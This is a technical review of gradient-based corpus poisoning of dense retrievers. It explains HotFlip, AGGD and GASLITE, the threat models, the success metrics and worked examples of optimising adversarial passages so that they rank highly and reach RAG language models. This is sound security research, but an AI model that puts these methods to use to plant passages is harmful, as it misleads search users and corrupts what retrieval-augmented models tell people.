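# Corpus poisoning of dense retrievers by gradient-based optimisation of passages

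## Dense retrieval and the poisoning of its corpus

Corpus poisoning is an attack on search systems in which someone adds passages to the searched collection to change what the system returns, without altering the search model. The gradient-based form targets dense retrievers, which represent queries and passages as vectors and rank passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which word changes would raise a passage's score, and can keep changing words until the passage ranks highly for many queries, including ones the attacker never had. The resulting passage usually reads as gibberish.

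Dense retrievers are used in semantic search engines and in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from retrieved passages. A passage ranked at the top of the results may therefore be shown to a person or included in a language model's input.

### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Most dense retrievers are dual encoders. A query encoder $E_Q$ converts the query into a vector, and a passage encoder $E_P$ converts each passage into a vector of the same size. The vector that a model assigns to a text is the text's embedding. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built both encoders from BERT, a pretrained language model, so that every embedding has 768 numbers. They scored a passage by the dot product:

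$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p) = \lVert E_Q(q)\rVert \, \lVert E_P(p)\rVert \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. Cosine similarity, the other common choice, divides by the two lengths, leaving only $\cos\theta$. The two measures can rank passages differently. For example, if the query embedding is (1, 0), a passage A at (0.9, 0.1) points in almost the same direction, while a passage B at (2, 2) is 45 degrees off. Cosine similarity ranks A first, with 0.99 against 0.71 for B. The dot product ranks B first, with 2 against 0.9 for A, only because B's embedding is longer. Karpukhin and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried retrieved about as well as the dot product, and kept the dot product for simplicity. The choice matters more to an attacker, because under the dot product a long embedding can make up for a large angle to the query.

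The system embeds all passages in advance and stores the embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, it embeds only the query and retrieves the k passages with the highest scores (top-k search). Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, contrast this with a cross-encoder, a network that takes query and passage together as one input. A cross-encoder has to process every passage again for each new query, which is impractical for a large collection, so engineers mostly use it to reorder a short list that a faster model has already retrieved. The dual encoder is fast because it gives each passage one fixed embedding, whatever the query. This also makes the attacker's task simpler, because the attacker only has to find a text whose single embedding lies close to many queries.

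Training decides where texts land in the space. For each question, Karpukhin and colleagues took one relevant passage $p^+$ and several irrelevant ones $p^-_j$, and minimised

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The training loss falls as the relevant passage outscores the irrelevant ones, which are all ordinary text from the collection. The loss does not directly cover strings of tokens (words or fragments of words) that nobody would write, so training does not guarantee where the encoder places such strings in the embedding space.

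BM25, the standard method of keyword search, gives a passage credit for each query term it contains, and more credit for rare terms. Unlike a dense retriever, it cannot match synonyms. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage about a "villain" answers. BM25's reliance on shared terms also limits an attacker, because a short passage can hold only so many of the terms that people search for. Dense retrieval does not have this limit, because a passage's embedding can lie near those of queries that share no word with the passage or with each other.

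BM25 is nonetheless a serious competitor. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested retrievers on datasets they had not been trained on, using nDCG@10, a measure of how well a system orders its first ten results. Three well-known dense models scored on average 2.8%, 7.4% and 47.7% below BM25. Newer models have reversed that result. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average nDCG@10 of 64.9 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 13 of the BEIR datasets, against 42.0 for BM25.

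### The retrievers and datasets in the experiments

A few models recur in research on poisoning. DPR, from Karpukhin and colleagues, has separate encoders for questions and passages, and comes in one version trained on a single question-answering dataset and another trained on several. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced ANCE, which changes how irrelevant passages are chosen for training. The partly trained model searches the entire corpus, and the wrong passages it ranks highest become the next negative examples. ANCE also uses the dot product, with one encoder for both queries and passages.

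Izacard and colleagues trained Contriever without human-labelled pairs. Their training procedure treats two random spans from the same document as a match and spans from other documents as mismatches. The model has one shared encoder and uses the dot product. Contriever-MS is the same model after further training on the labelled MS MARCO dataset. The two behave so differently under attack that confusing them would spoil any comparison, and this is an easy mistake to make because Li and colleagues call Contriever-MS "Contriever".

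TAS-B is trained partly by distillation, which means it learns to imitate the scores of slower models, in this case a cross-encoder and ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token of a text. Dragon+ is a version of DRAGON, which Li and colleagues list alongside TAS-B as a BERT-style retriever that owes its gains to distillation. E5 and MiniLM both use cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) report in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that E5 has 109 million parameters and MiniLM has 23 million, and that users had downloaded MiniLM more than 300 million times.

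The newest group consists of embedding models built on large language models. The six that Li and colleagues tested have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all use cosine similarity. Most take the embedding from the last token of the text, whereas BERT-style models average over the tokens or use a special opening token. The LLM-based models also put a short description of the search task in front of each query.

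Most of the experiments use two datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Natural Questions pairs questions that people typed into Google with passages from Wikipedia, and its usual corpus has 2.68 million passages. MS MARCO has 8.84 million web passages and about half a million search queries for training. BEIR, a collection by Thakur and colleagues, contains 18 datasets from nine kinds of task, including Natural Questions, with MS MARCO reported separately. Its corpora range from 3,633 documents to almost 15 million. The poisoning studies use the smaller BEIR version of Natural Questions, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues searched a different cut of Wikipedia with 21 million passages.

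### What counts as corpus poisoning

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, gave "corpus poisoning" the meaning it has in most of this research. The attacker writes a set of adversarial passages, tiny compared with the corpus, and optimises their tokens so that the passages rank highly for a chosen range of queries. The attack succeeds on a query if at least one of these passages is in the top k results. The attacker optimises the passages on sample queries, and the researchers test them on others.

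Training-data poisoning requires the attacker to place text where a developer will train on it, and it damages the model's weights. Corpus poisoning does not change the weights. It takes effect once the operator indexes the new passages and ends when someone deletes them. Another related attack edits one document so that it ranks higher for one query. Researchers evaluate that attack document by document, whereas Zhong and colleagues evaluate corpus poisoning by its effect on the retrieval system over a set of unseen queries.

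Papers use "corpus poisoning" in different senses. Schuster and colleagues used it in the title of a 2020 paper to refer to the poisoning of training text. *Led to Mislead* (2026) separates corpus poisoning from attacks that promote one document for one query, but also counts corruption of the training corpus as poisoning. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider only the searched corpus and treat the single-query attack as the easiest case of the same problem.

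### What the attacker knows

The experiments differ considerably in how much access they give the attacker. A white-box attacker can read the retriever's weights and compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker can do neither. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume white-box access, partly to measure the worst case and partly because many good retrievers are public, including, by their count, seven of the ten best performers at the time. This makes the assumption reasonable, but the attacker still has to find out which model a given search service runs, and passages optimised on one retriever seldom work on another.

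For knowledge of the queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels:

- The attacker knows the exact queries, usually just one.
- The attacker knows the topic. The attacker might want to reach everyone who asks about a certain public figure, and has some sample queries about that person but not the ones that users will later type.
- The attacker knows almost nothing and aims at queries on any subject, with only a broad sample to work from.

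Zhong and colleagues studied the last case. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the topic case the realistic one because people who manipulate search results generally want to reach a particular audience. Targeting a topic is also much easier than targeting arbitrary queries, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which case it applies to.

The attacker may or may not be able to read the corpus. An attacker who cannot read it does not know what score a passage must beat to enter the top results for a query, and so tries to maximise the passage's similarity to the sample queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif work under this restriction. Zhong and colleagues allow the attacker slightly more access, since their search starts from a random passage of the corpus.

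The attacks also differ in that Zhong and colleagues' main experiments leave all 50 tokens free to change, and the passage carries no message, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif fix a harmful statement at the start and optimise only the text after it. Ben-Tov and Sharif also stress that an attacker submits text, which the search system must split into tokens again, and the resulting sequence may differ from the one the attacker optimised.

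These attacks assume that the attacker can get passages into the corpus. Zhong and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can contribute, and Ben-Tov and Sharif add open-source documentation, customer-service records and ordinary web pages. Systems that index such sources routinely take in text from strangers, which makes insertion plausible. But moderators and spam filters remove nonsense, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, so a planted passage may not survive. Indexing can also change a passage's embedding. Karpukhin and colleagues cut Wikipedia articles into blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each, so a planted passage could easily share its block with genuine text, which would shift the embedding. Experiments that add finished passages directly to a benchmark corpus bypass these obstacles.

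### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, ASR@k: the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the top k results. With $A$ for the set of adversarial passages and $Q$ for the test queries,

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{\left|\{\,q \in Q : A \cap \text{Top-}k(q) \neq \emptyset\,\}\right|}{|Q|}$$

ASR@k, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call appeared@k, is the share of queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears in the top k results. Suppose an attacker adds 10 passages to a corpus of a million, and researchers run 200 test queries. One adversarial passage appears in the top ten for 30 queries, and three appear for another 12. ASR@10 is therefore 42 out of 200, or 21%. Each of the 42 queries counts equally, regardless of how many adversarial passages appear in its top ten or where they rank.

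ASR@20 can never be lower than ASR@10 for the same search results, so figures with different values of k are not directly comparable. Zhong and colleagues mostly report ASR@20, as do Li and colleagues. Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly report ASR@10, because a page of Google results commonly shows ten. Neither figure measures whether a user believed the poisoned passage, which may appear alongside up to 19 genuine results, or whether a language model repeated it.

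The poisoning rate is the number of adversarial passages as a share of all passages in the corpus. In the example it is 0.001%. The same 50 passages give very different rates in different corpora, as simple division of the corpus sizes in Thakur and colleagues shows:

| Corpus | Passages | Test queries | Poisoning rate with 50 added passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 0.0006% |
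| HotpotQA (questions on Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 7,405 | 0.0010% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 0.0019% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 648 | 0.09% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 25,657 | 1,000 | 0.19% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,674 | 1,406 | 0.57% |

A very low poisoning rate, though it looks alarming, measures the attacker's effort more than the difficulty of the task. To reach the top k results for a query, an adversarial passage only has to score higher than the genuine passage in k-th place. A larger corpus makes this harder only to the extent that it contains more good answers.

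### Early work

People manipulated search results long before dense retrieval existed. Web spam was already a research subject by 2005, when the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web took place; *SentAttack* (2026), a black-box attack on dense retrievers, cites its proceedings. Gradient-based attacks on text began outside search, with text classifiers. In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip, which uses a gradient to estimate which token replacements will most change a classifier's output. Wallace and colleagues followed in 2019 with "universal triggers", single phrases that mislead a classifier when placed in front of any input. Song, Rush and Shmatikov brought crafted text to retrieval in 2020 with *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, where each passage targeted a single query. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip to test whether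 a few passages could be retrieved for a broad range of queries that the attacker had never seen.

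## The objective and the gradient approximation behind HotFlip

To make a passage rank highly for many queries, Zhong and colleagues maximised its average similarity to a set of sample queries. They used the gradient estimate from HotFlip to choose token changes to raise this average.

### From top-k success to average similarity

The attacker's real aim is a place in the top k results, and Ben-Tov and Sharif derive the average-similarity objective from that aim. Let $S$ be the attacker's sample queries, and let $\varepsilon_q$ be the score of the genuine passage in k-th place for query $q$. The attacker would like to maximise the share of queries for which a single adversarial passage $a$ scores above $\varepsilon_q$:

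$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(q,a)>\varepsilon_q\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Even an attacker who knew the thresholds would find this quantity hard to work with. The count stays the same under most small changes to the passage's embedding, so its gradient is almost always zero and gives no direction for the search. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore drop the thresholds and maximise the average similarity, which is also Zhong and colleagues' objective:

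$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a)$$

Ben-Tov and Sharif checked this substitute by recording both quantities while their attack optimised one passage for one topic. The ASR@10 on held-out queries rose with the average similarity. This is a fairly easy test, because queries about one topic tend to lie close together. When queries are scattered, the average similarity can be high even if the attack succeeds on few of them, as the worked example below shows.

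The objective has a simpler form. The passage's embedding is the same in every term of the sum, so it can come outside:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a)=\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}E_Q(q)\Big)^{\top}E_P(a)=\bar q^{\top}E_P(a)$$

The vector $\bar q$ is the query centroid, the average embedding of the queries. The passage embedding's mean dot product with the queries equals its dot product with the centroid, and the same holds for the gradients. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, replaced each batch of queries with its centroid, which made the attack much faster. For a fixed batch, this leaves the objective unchanged, so any difference in success must come from something else, such as the random starting passage or the choice of batches.

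The identity also holds for cosine similarity if the attacker scales each query embedding to length 1 before averaging. It fails for ColBERT because ColBERT compares a query and a passage token by token and adds up the best matches, and a sum of maxima is not linear in the query.

### Why the attacker cannot search directly

Scoring every possible passage and keeping the best is infeasible. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 give $32{,}500^{30}$ sequences, or about $10^{135}$. At a billion passages per second, scoring them all would take more than $10^{118}$ years. Zhong and colleagues use 50-token passages, for which the same vocabulary gives more than $10^{225}$ sequences.

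If the attacker could submit a vector instead of a text, the attack would require almost no search. Under cosine similarity, the best vector points in the direction of the centroid. Under the dot product there is no best vector, because doubling the length of a vector with a positive score doubles the score. Ben-Tov and Sharif use such vectors to estimate how well an ideal attack would do. But a search system accepts only text, and there is no simple formula for finding a text with a given embedding.

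The attacker could instead treat the token embeddings at the encoder's input as free vectors and adjust them by gradient ascent. The similarity would rise, but the vectors would drift to points that do not correspond to any token. Su and colleagues warn that the result may be far from any valid text. Moving each vector to the nearest token's embedding would restore a text, but could easily undo the gain in similarity. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace and colleagues tried a method of this type, projected gradient descent, and found that HotFlip's linear approximation converged faster.

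### Estimating the effect of a token change

HotFlip works with actual tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to predict which replacements are worth trying. Write $F(a)=\bar q^{\top}E_P(a)$ for the average similarity. Suppose that token $t$, with embedding $e_t$, stands at position $i$ of the passage. The gradient of $F$ with respect to that embedding, $g_i=\nabla_{e_t}F(a)$, gives the rate at which the similarity changes as the embedding moves in each direction. Replacing $t$ with another token $t'$ moves the embedding by $e_{t'}-e_t$. If the rate stayed constant along the way, the similarity would change by

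$$\Delta F\approx(e_{t'}-e_t)^{\top}g_i$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It treats the encoder as if it were linear around the current passage.

The original method, from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2017), changed single characters to fool a text classifier. *OutFlip* (2021), which uses the method to generate sentences outside a classifier's known categories, gives a word-level version. It represents each word as a vector of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary, and a flip as a vector with −1 at the old word's place and +1 at the new one's. The estimated change is the dot product of the flip vector with the gradient. This equals the result of the formula above, because the −1 selects $e_t$ and the +1 selects $e_{t'}$. As *OutFlip* presents it, the method also requires the two words to be similar in meaning and the same part of speech. Zhong and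 colleagues have no such requirement, since their passage does not need to keep its original meaning. The lack of this requirement helps explain why their results are gibberish.

Testing every replacement at one position exactly would require running the encoder about 32,500 times. The gradient approximation requires one forward and one backward pass, then a single matrix multiplication to give an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

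Zhong and colleagues rank the replacements by $e_{t'}^{\top}g_i$ alone, without the $e_t$ term. This doesn't change the order at a single position, because $e_t^{\top}g_i$ is the same for every replacement. However, the term is needed to predict whether a replacement would improve on the current token.

The omitted term matters when comparing replacements at different positions, because each position has its own current token and usually its own gradient, so the amount subtracted differs. A token that scores highly at two positions without the term may add little at one of them because the token already there is nearly as good. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which uses HotFlip to alter reasoning traces so that other models learn less from them, picks the best combination of position and token directly from the estimates, so it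 keeps the full difference. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) tries all positions but omits the term. This is safe because it uses the estimates only to select 50 tokens at each position, then chooses between them by exact loss.

### The search loop

Zhong and colleagues build each 50-token passage as follows:

1. Start with a random passage from the corpus.
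2. Draw a batch of 64 sample queries and choose a random position in the passage.
3. Calculate the gradient at that position, estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest estimates. These form the candidate set.
4. Put each candidate into the passage in turn, run the encoder, and calculate the actual average similarity to the batch.
5. Keep the best candidate if it beats the current token. Otherwise leave the passage unchanged.
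6. Return to step 2, for a total of 5,000 steps.

Zhong and colleagues do not mention the condition in step 5 when they describe the procedure, but both Su and colleagues and the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues include it. Without it, the loop would have to accept the best of the 100 candidates even when the current token was better than all of them.

Over 5,000 steps, the loop visits each position about 100 times and scores half a million candidate passages exactly. It never backtracks, so it can end at a passage that no single replacement improves, even though changing two tokens together would. The batch of 64 queries also changes at each step. A replacement that raises the average for one batch may lower it for the full set, so the condition in step 5 does not guarantee steady progress on the full objective.

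The starting text made only a small difference in the one comparison Zhong and colleagues report. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, with ten passages, the attack's success rate was 98.1% when they started from natural text and 95.8% when they started from 50 copies of a placeholder token.

Exact scoring in step 4 is necessary because the estimate is often wrong about which token is best. When Su and colleagues compared the estimated ranking of replacements with the true one, the gradient identified the best token only 9% of the time, but came within the top ten 58% of the time. The machine-translation attack had the same problem, and *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* describes scoring at least ten candidates as critical to strong results.

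The estimate is rough but far better than guessing. Su and colleagues also ran the loop with candidates drawn at random from the vocabulary. In one comparison on Natural Questions, this random search needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30. Each candidate requires a run of the encoder, so the random search was about 30 times slower.

### A worked example

A very small encoder makes it possible to check the estimate by hand. Suppose that the vocabulary has four words with these embeddings:

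| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| drum | (0, 2) |
| moss | (2, 0) |
| tide | (3, 2) |
| lamp | (1, −2) |

The encoder's output for a two-word passage is the average of its two word embeddings. The two sample queries have embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both of length 1, and their centroid is (0.6, 0).

The search starts from "drum moss", whose embedding is (1, 1). Its dot products with the two queries are 1.4 and −0.2, which average 0.6. Its dot product with the centroid is also 0.6, as the identity requires. Each word contributes half of the passage's embedding, so the gradient at either position is half the centroid, (0.3, 0).

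Suppose the loop picks the first position. Replacing "drum" with "tide" moves the embedding there by (3, 0), so the estimated gain is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The new passage, "tide moss", has the embedding (2.5, 1) and an average similarity of 1.5, exactly 0.9 higher than before. The estimates for "moss" and "lamp" are also exact.

This is true of any encoder that averages its token embeddings, or applies a fixed matrix $W$ to that average, if the retriever uses the dot product. For a passage of $m$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$,

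$$F(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar q^{\top}We_{t_j},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{m}W^{\top}\bar q$$

The gradient is the same whatever the tokens are, so the rate of change really is constant and the Taylor approximation has no error.

Under cosine similarity, the division by length makes the gradient depend on the passage. The score of "drum moss" becomes 0.6 divided by √2, or 0.42, and the gradient at each position is about (0.106, −0.106). The table compares the estimated and actual gains from replacing "drum":

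| Replacement | Dot product: estimated gain | Dot product: actual gain | Cosine: estimated gain | Cosine: actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tide | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| moss | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| lamp | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

For cosine similarity, the estimates are too high, and the worst replacement has the highest one. They are also impossible, because the average cosine similarity to these two queries cannot exceed 0.6, the length of the centroid, and the estimate for "lamp" would bring the score to 0.95. An attacker who tried only the top candidate would choose "lamp" instead of "moss", which has the highest score when all three are scored exactly.

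A two-word passage exaggerates this error, because one replacement changes half of the average. In a 50-token passage, one replacement changes only a fiftieth of the average, and the length of the embedding barely changes. In real encoders, the many nonlinear layers cause a larger error, because changing one token alters how the model processes all the others. HotFlip therefore has to recalculate the gradient as the passage changes.

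If the $e_t$ term is left out in this example, "tide" scores $e_{t'}^{\top}g_i = 0.9$ at both positions under the dot product. But replacing "drum" gains 0.9, while replacing "moss" gains only 0.3, because "moss" already contributes 0.6.

If the loop continues under the dot product, it also replaces "moss" and ends at "tide tide", with an average similarity of 1.8. No two-word passage has a higher average, but the attacker may still prefer "moss moss", which scores 1.2 with both queries, while "tide tide" scores 3.4 with one and 0.2 with the other. If the k-th genuine passage for each query scores 1, "moss moss" reaches the top k for both queries and "tide tide" for only one.

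Ben-Tov and Sharif write that fully maximising the objective guarantees a place in the top k, but under cosine similarity the example contradicts this too. The best possible passage, "moss moss", scores 0.6 with each query, so it misses the top k for both if the genuine passages in k-th place score 0.7. An attacker who can add two passages would reach both, because "tide tide" scores 0.94 with the first query and "lamp moss" scores 0.94 with the second.

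### One passage for each group of queries

Zhong and colleagues extend the attack to several passages by dividing the sample queries into groups and running a separate search for each group's passage. They form the groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns each query embedding to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Producing ten passages takes ten searches, but these are independent and can run at the same time on different processors.

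Some of the resulting groups share a topic. One is about basketball, and its passage, though unreadable, includes "bulls" and "russell", the names of a famous team and a famous player. Other groups are related more by the form of the question. In one that Zhong and colleagues show, a question about the number of lakes in New York State appears with one about the number of judges on the Supreme Court. An encoder can evidently place such questions close together, so that one passage can be retrieved for all of them.

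K-means suits this attack for a reason that the worked example hints at. When all query embeddings have length 1, the highest average cosine similarity that any passage can have with a group equals the length of the group's centroid. The centroid is long when the queries point in similar directions and short when they are scattered. K-means minimises the total squared distance from the queries to their centres, which in this case works out as

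$$\sum_i n_i\big(1-\lVert\bar q_i\rVert^2\big)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of queries in group $i$ and $\bar q_i$ is its centroid. The algorithm therefore favours groups with long centroids, for which a single passage can do well. Ben-Tov and Sharif offer a related argument, that k-means maximises the similarity between pairs of queries in the same group. That is correct only after dividing each group's total by the number of queries in it, a step missing from their derivation.

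They also compared k-means with other ways of grouping the queries, including DBSCAN, which forms groups from dense regions, and k-medoids, which uses actual queries as centres. To avoid running a full attack each time, they placed an ideal vector at the centre of each group and measured how many held-out MS MARCO queries would retrieve it. K-means was the best overall. For some models, including MiniLM, a greedy method did slightly better when the attacker had fewer than 100 passages, by about 0.5% in one comparison. The greedy method repeatedly picks the vector that would be retrieved for the most remaining queries, but it requires the score of the tenth-ranked passage for every query, which an attacker without access to the corpus does not have.

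None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best set of passages. The attacker wants a fixed number of passages that together reach as many queries as possible, where a passage reaches a query if it beats that query's threshold. The best choice for one passage depends on which queries the others already reach, so choosing the passages that reach the most queries individually may not give the best set. This resembles set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with a limited number of sets from a given list. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time.

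Ben-Tov and Sharif claim that the attacker's problem is also NP-hard, and try to prove it by converting set cover into it. The proof as printed does not establish the claim. It turns every item into a query but leaves out the list of permitted sets, which is what makes set cover difficult. It also represents a set of several items by a vector longer than the problem allows. The claim may still be true, and the similarity to set cover is a good reason to expect it. In practice, attackers use k-means as an approximation, so the success rates in these experiments may understate what the best set of the same number of passages could achieve.

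## Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent and GASLITE

HotFlip tests replacements at one randomly chosen position per step. Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD), developed by Su and colleagues, spreads the tests over every position in the passage. GASLITE, from Ben-Tov and Sharif, still picks positions at random, but it can change 20 of them per iteration and uses a more careful gradient estimate. Both methods still score candidates exactly, as HotFlip does.

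### Wasted steps in HotFlip

Su and colleagues illustrate the problem with a passage of two tokens. If no candidate at the first position improves the passage, HotFlip still has a one in two chance of picking that position again at the next step and repeating the same tests. If no candidate at either position improves the passage, HotFlip keeps repeating the same tests until its steps run out.

In a longer passage, HotFlip is less likely to draw the same position twice in a row, but repeated draws still accumulate over the search. Suppose a passage has 30 tokens and only one position where a replacement would help. HotFlip needs 30 draws on average to find that position, while a search that never repeated a position would need 15.5.

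This criticism applies fully only if the sample queries stay the same. Zhong and colleagues draw a new batch of queries at every step, so the gradient and scores are different when the search returns to a position, and a second attempt there may succeed even if the first failed.

HotFlip also makes poor use of the gradient. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, but HotFlip uses it at only one. With 150 candidates, a HotFlip step runs the encoder 140 times on the tokens ranked 11 to 150 at that position, although the top ten contain the best token 58% of the time. It tests none of the top-ranked tokens at the other positions.

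### How AGGD chooses candidates

AGGD divides its candidates equally among the positions. For a passage of $m$ tokens and a candidate set of size $n$, each position gets $k=n/m$ candidates. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with an initial passage and set the tier $d$ to 1.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_i$ at each of the $m$ positions.
3. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by $e_v^{\top}g_i$, where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. In the first tier, take the top $k$ tokens.
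4. Combine the $m$ lists. This gives $n$ candidate passages, each of which differs from the current passage in one token.
5. Run the encoder on all $n$ candidates and calculate their exact average similarity to the queries.
6. If the best candidate beats the current passage, adopt it and go back to the first tier. If not, keep the current passage and move to the next tier, which holds ranks $k+1$ to $2k$ at each position, then $2k+1$ to $3k$, and so on.
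7. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Su and colleagues give the example of a 30-token passage with 150 candidates. HotFlip would test the 150 highest-ranked tokens at one position, while AGGD tests the five highest-ranked tokens at each of the 30 positions. Both methods run the encoder on 150 candidates, so exact scoring takes the same amount of compute. AGGD has to rank the vocabulary 30 times instead of once. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens and 768-dimensional embeddings, this takes about 750 million multiplications, fewer than a single run of a BERT-sized encoder on the passage.

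If none of the 150 candidates improves the passage, AGGD tests the tokens ranked 6 to 10 at every position, then those ranked 11 to 15. After 30 failed steps in a row, it has tested the top 150 tokens at all 30 positions, or 4,500 replacements, without testing any twice. HotFlip draws positions at random, so it needs about 120 steps on average to draw all 30 and cover the same replacements.

AGGD gives every position the same number of candidate tokens, so it uses the estimate only to rank tokens within a position and compares positions by exact scoring. It can therefore safely leave the current token's contribution out of the estimate. The drawback is that a position where the current token is already excellent gets as many candidates as one where almost any change would help.

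The printed pseudocode has a small error: it starts the tier $d$ at 0 and selects the tokens between ranks $(d-1)k$ and $dk$, which is an empty range when $d=0$. The intended rule is clear from the text, where the top $n/m$ tokens are tested first. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally and treated an empty set as a failed step would still work, but it would lose one step at the start and another after every improvement, because the pseudocode also resets the tier to 0.

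### Testing the candidate sets

Su and colleagues tested directly whether AGGD proposes better replacements. Using Contriever and Natural Questions, they took a random passage and generated 150 candidates each with AGGD, HotFlip and random selection. They measured the share of validation queries for which each candidate outscored the annotated relevant passage, and repeated this 400 times. AGGD's candidates did better on average. Its set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's. On Contriever-MS and ANCE, AGGD's set contained the best candidate more than 92% of the time.

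These shares add up to nearly 100%, so "the best candidate" presumably means the best across the three sets combined. A 30-token passage has almost a million possible single-token replacements, and the test does not show how close AGGD came to the best of those.

The test is strong evidence about a single step but weaker evidence about the finished passage. HotFlip is at a great disadvantage in any one step because all its candidates are at one position, which may be a poor one. Over thousands of steps it visits every position many times, so much of that disadvantage disappears. In the full attacks, AGGD did much better than HotFlip on ANCE but only slightly better on Contriever.

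Su and colleagues ran two further experiments on Natural Questions with three retrievers. In the first, they varied the size of the candidate set, using 30, 60, 90 and 150. Larger sets generally gave higher success rates but required proportionally more computation per step. In the second, they kept the candidate set at 100 and varied the passage length from 5 to 100 tokens. Longer passages generally did better once the search had converged.

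The second result is more surprising than it looks, because a longer passage leaves fewer candidates for each position:

| Passage length | Candidates per position |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 |

At 100 tokens, AGGD tests only the top-ranked token at each position, which is usually not the best one there. The extra positions evidently more than made up for this. Su and colleagues explain that longer passages do better because they can reach more of the embedding space. The comparison favours long passages in one respect, because the experiment fixed the number of candidates instead of the computing time, and the encoder needs more computation for 100 tokens than for 5.

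On Contriever, the search was still improving when it stopped, although the annotated passage already outscored the adversarial one for only about 20% of validation queries. On ANCE and the two versions of DPR, the search had levelled off while the annotated passage still scored higher for a large share of queries. More steps would therefore probably strengthen the attack on Contriever but do little against the other three retrievers unless the search method changed.

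### Determinism and local optima

Su and colleagues describe AGGD's search as deterministic, which is true only for a fixed initial passage and the same queries in the same order. AGGD then always makes the same choices, because it never draws a position at random. The initial passage and the query batches can still vary, so Su and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over four random runs.

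Replacing the random draw with a fixed rule also did not make the results more consistent. In the single-passage attacks on Natural Questions, the success rate varied more between runs with AGGD than with HotFlip on all five retrievers. On MS MARCO, it varied more with AGGD on two of the five. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only four runs.

Changing the query batch also weakens the tier rule. If the queries and the passage stay the same, so does the gradient, and the second tier contains exactly the tokens ranked just below those already tested. A new batch changes the ranking, so ranks 6 to 10 may include tokens that AGGD has just rejected, while some of the new top five go untested.

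Like HotFlip, AGGD can get stuck at a local optimum, where no single token replacement helps but replacing two tokens at once would. For example, suppose, as in the previous section, that the encoder averages the token embeddings and the retriever uses cosine similarity. There is one query, with embedding (1, 0), and the vocabulary has three words: "fern" at (4, 1), "coal" at (1, 3) and "sail" at (1, −3).

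| Passage | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| fern fern | (4, 1) | 0.97 |
| fern coal | (2.5, 2) | 0.78 |
| fern sail | (2.5, −1) | 0.93 |
| coal sail | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

A search that reaches "fern fern" stays there. Replacing either word with "coal" or "sail" lowers the score, so AGGD rejects every candidate in every tier. Reaching the best passage, "coal sail", requires replacing both words at once, because "coal" moves the embedding up and "sail" moves it down, and the two effects cancel.

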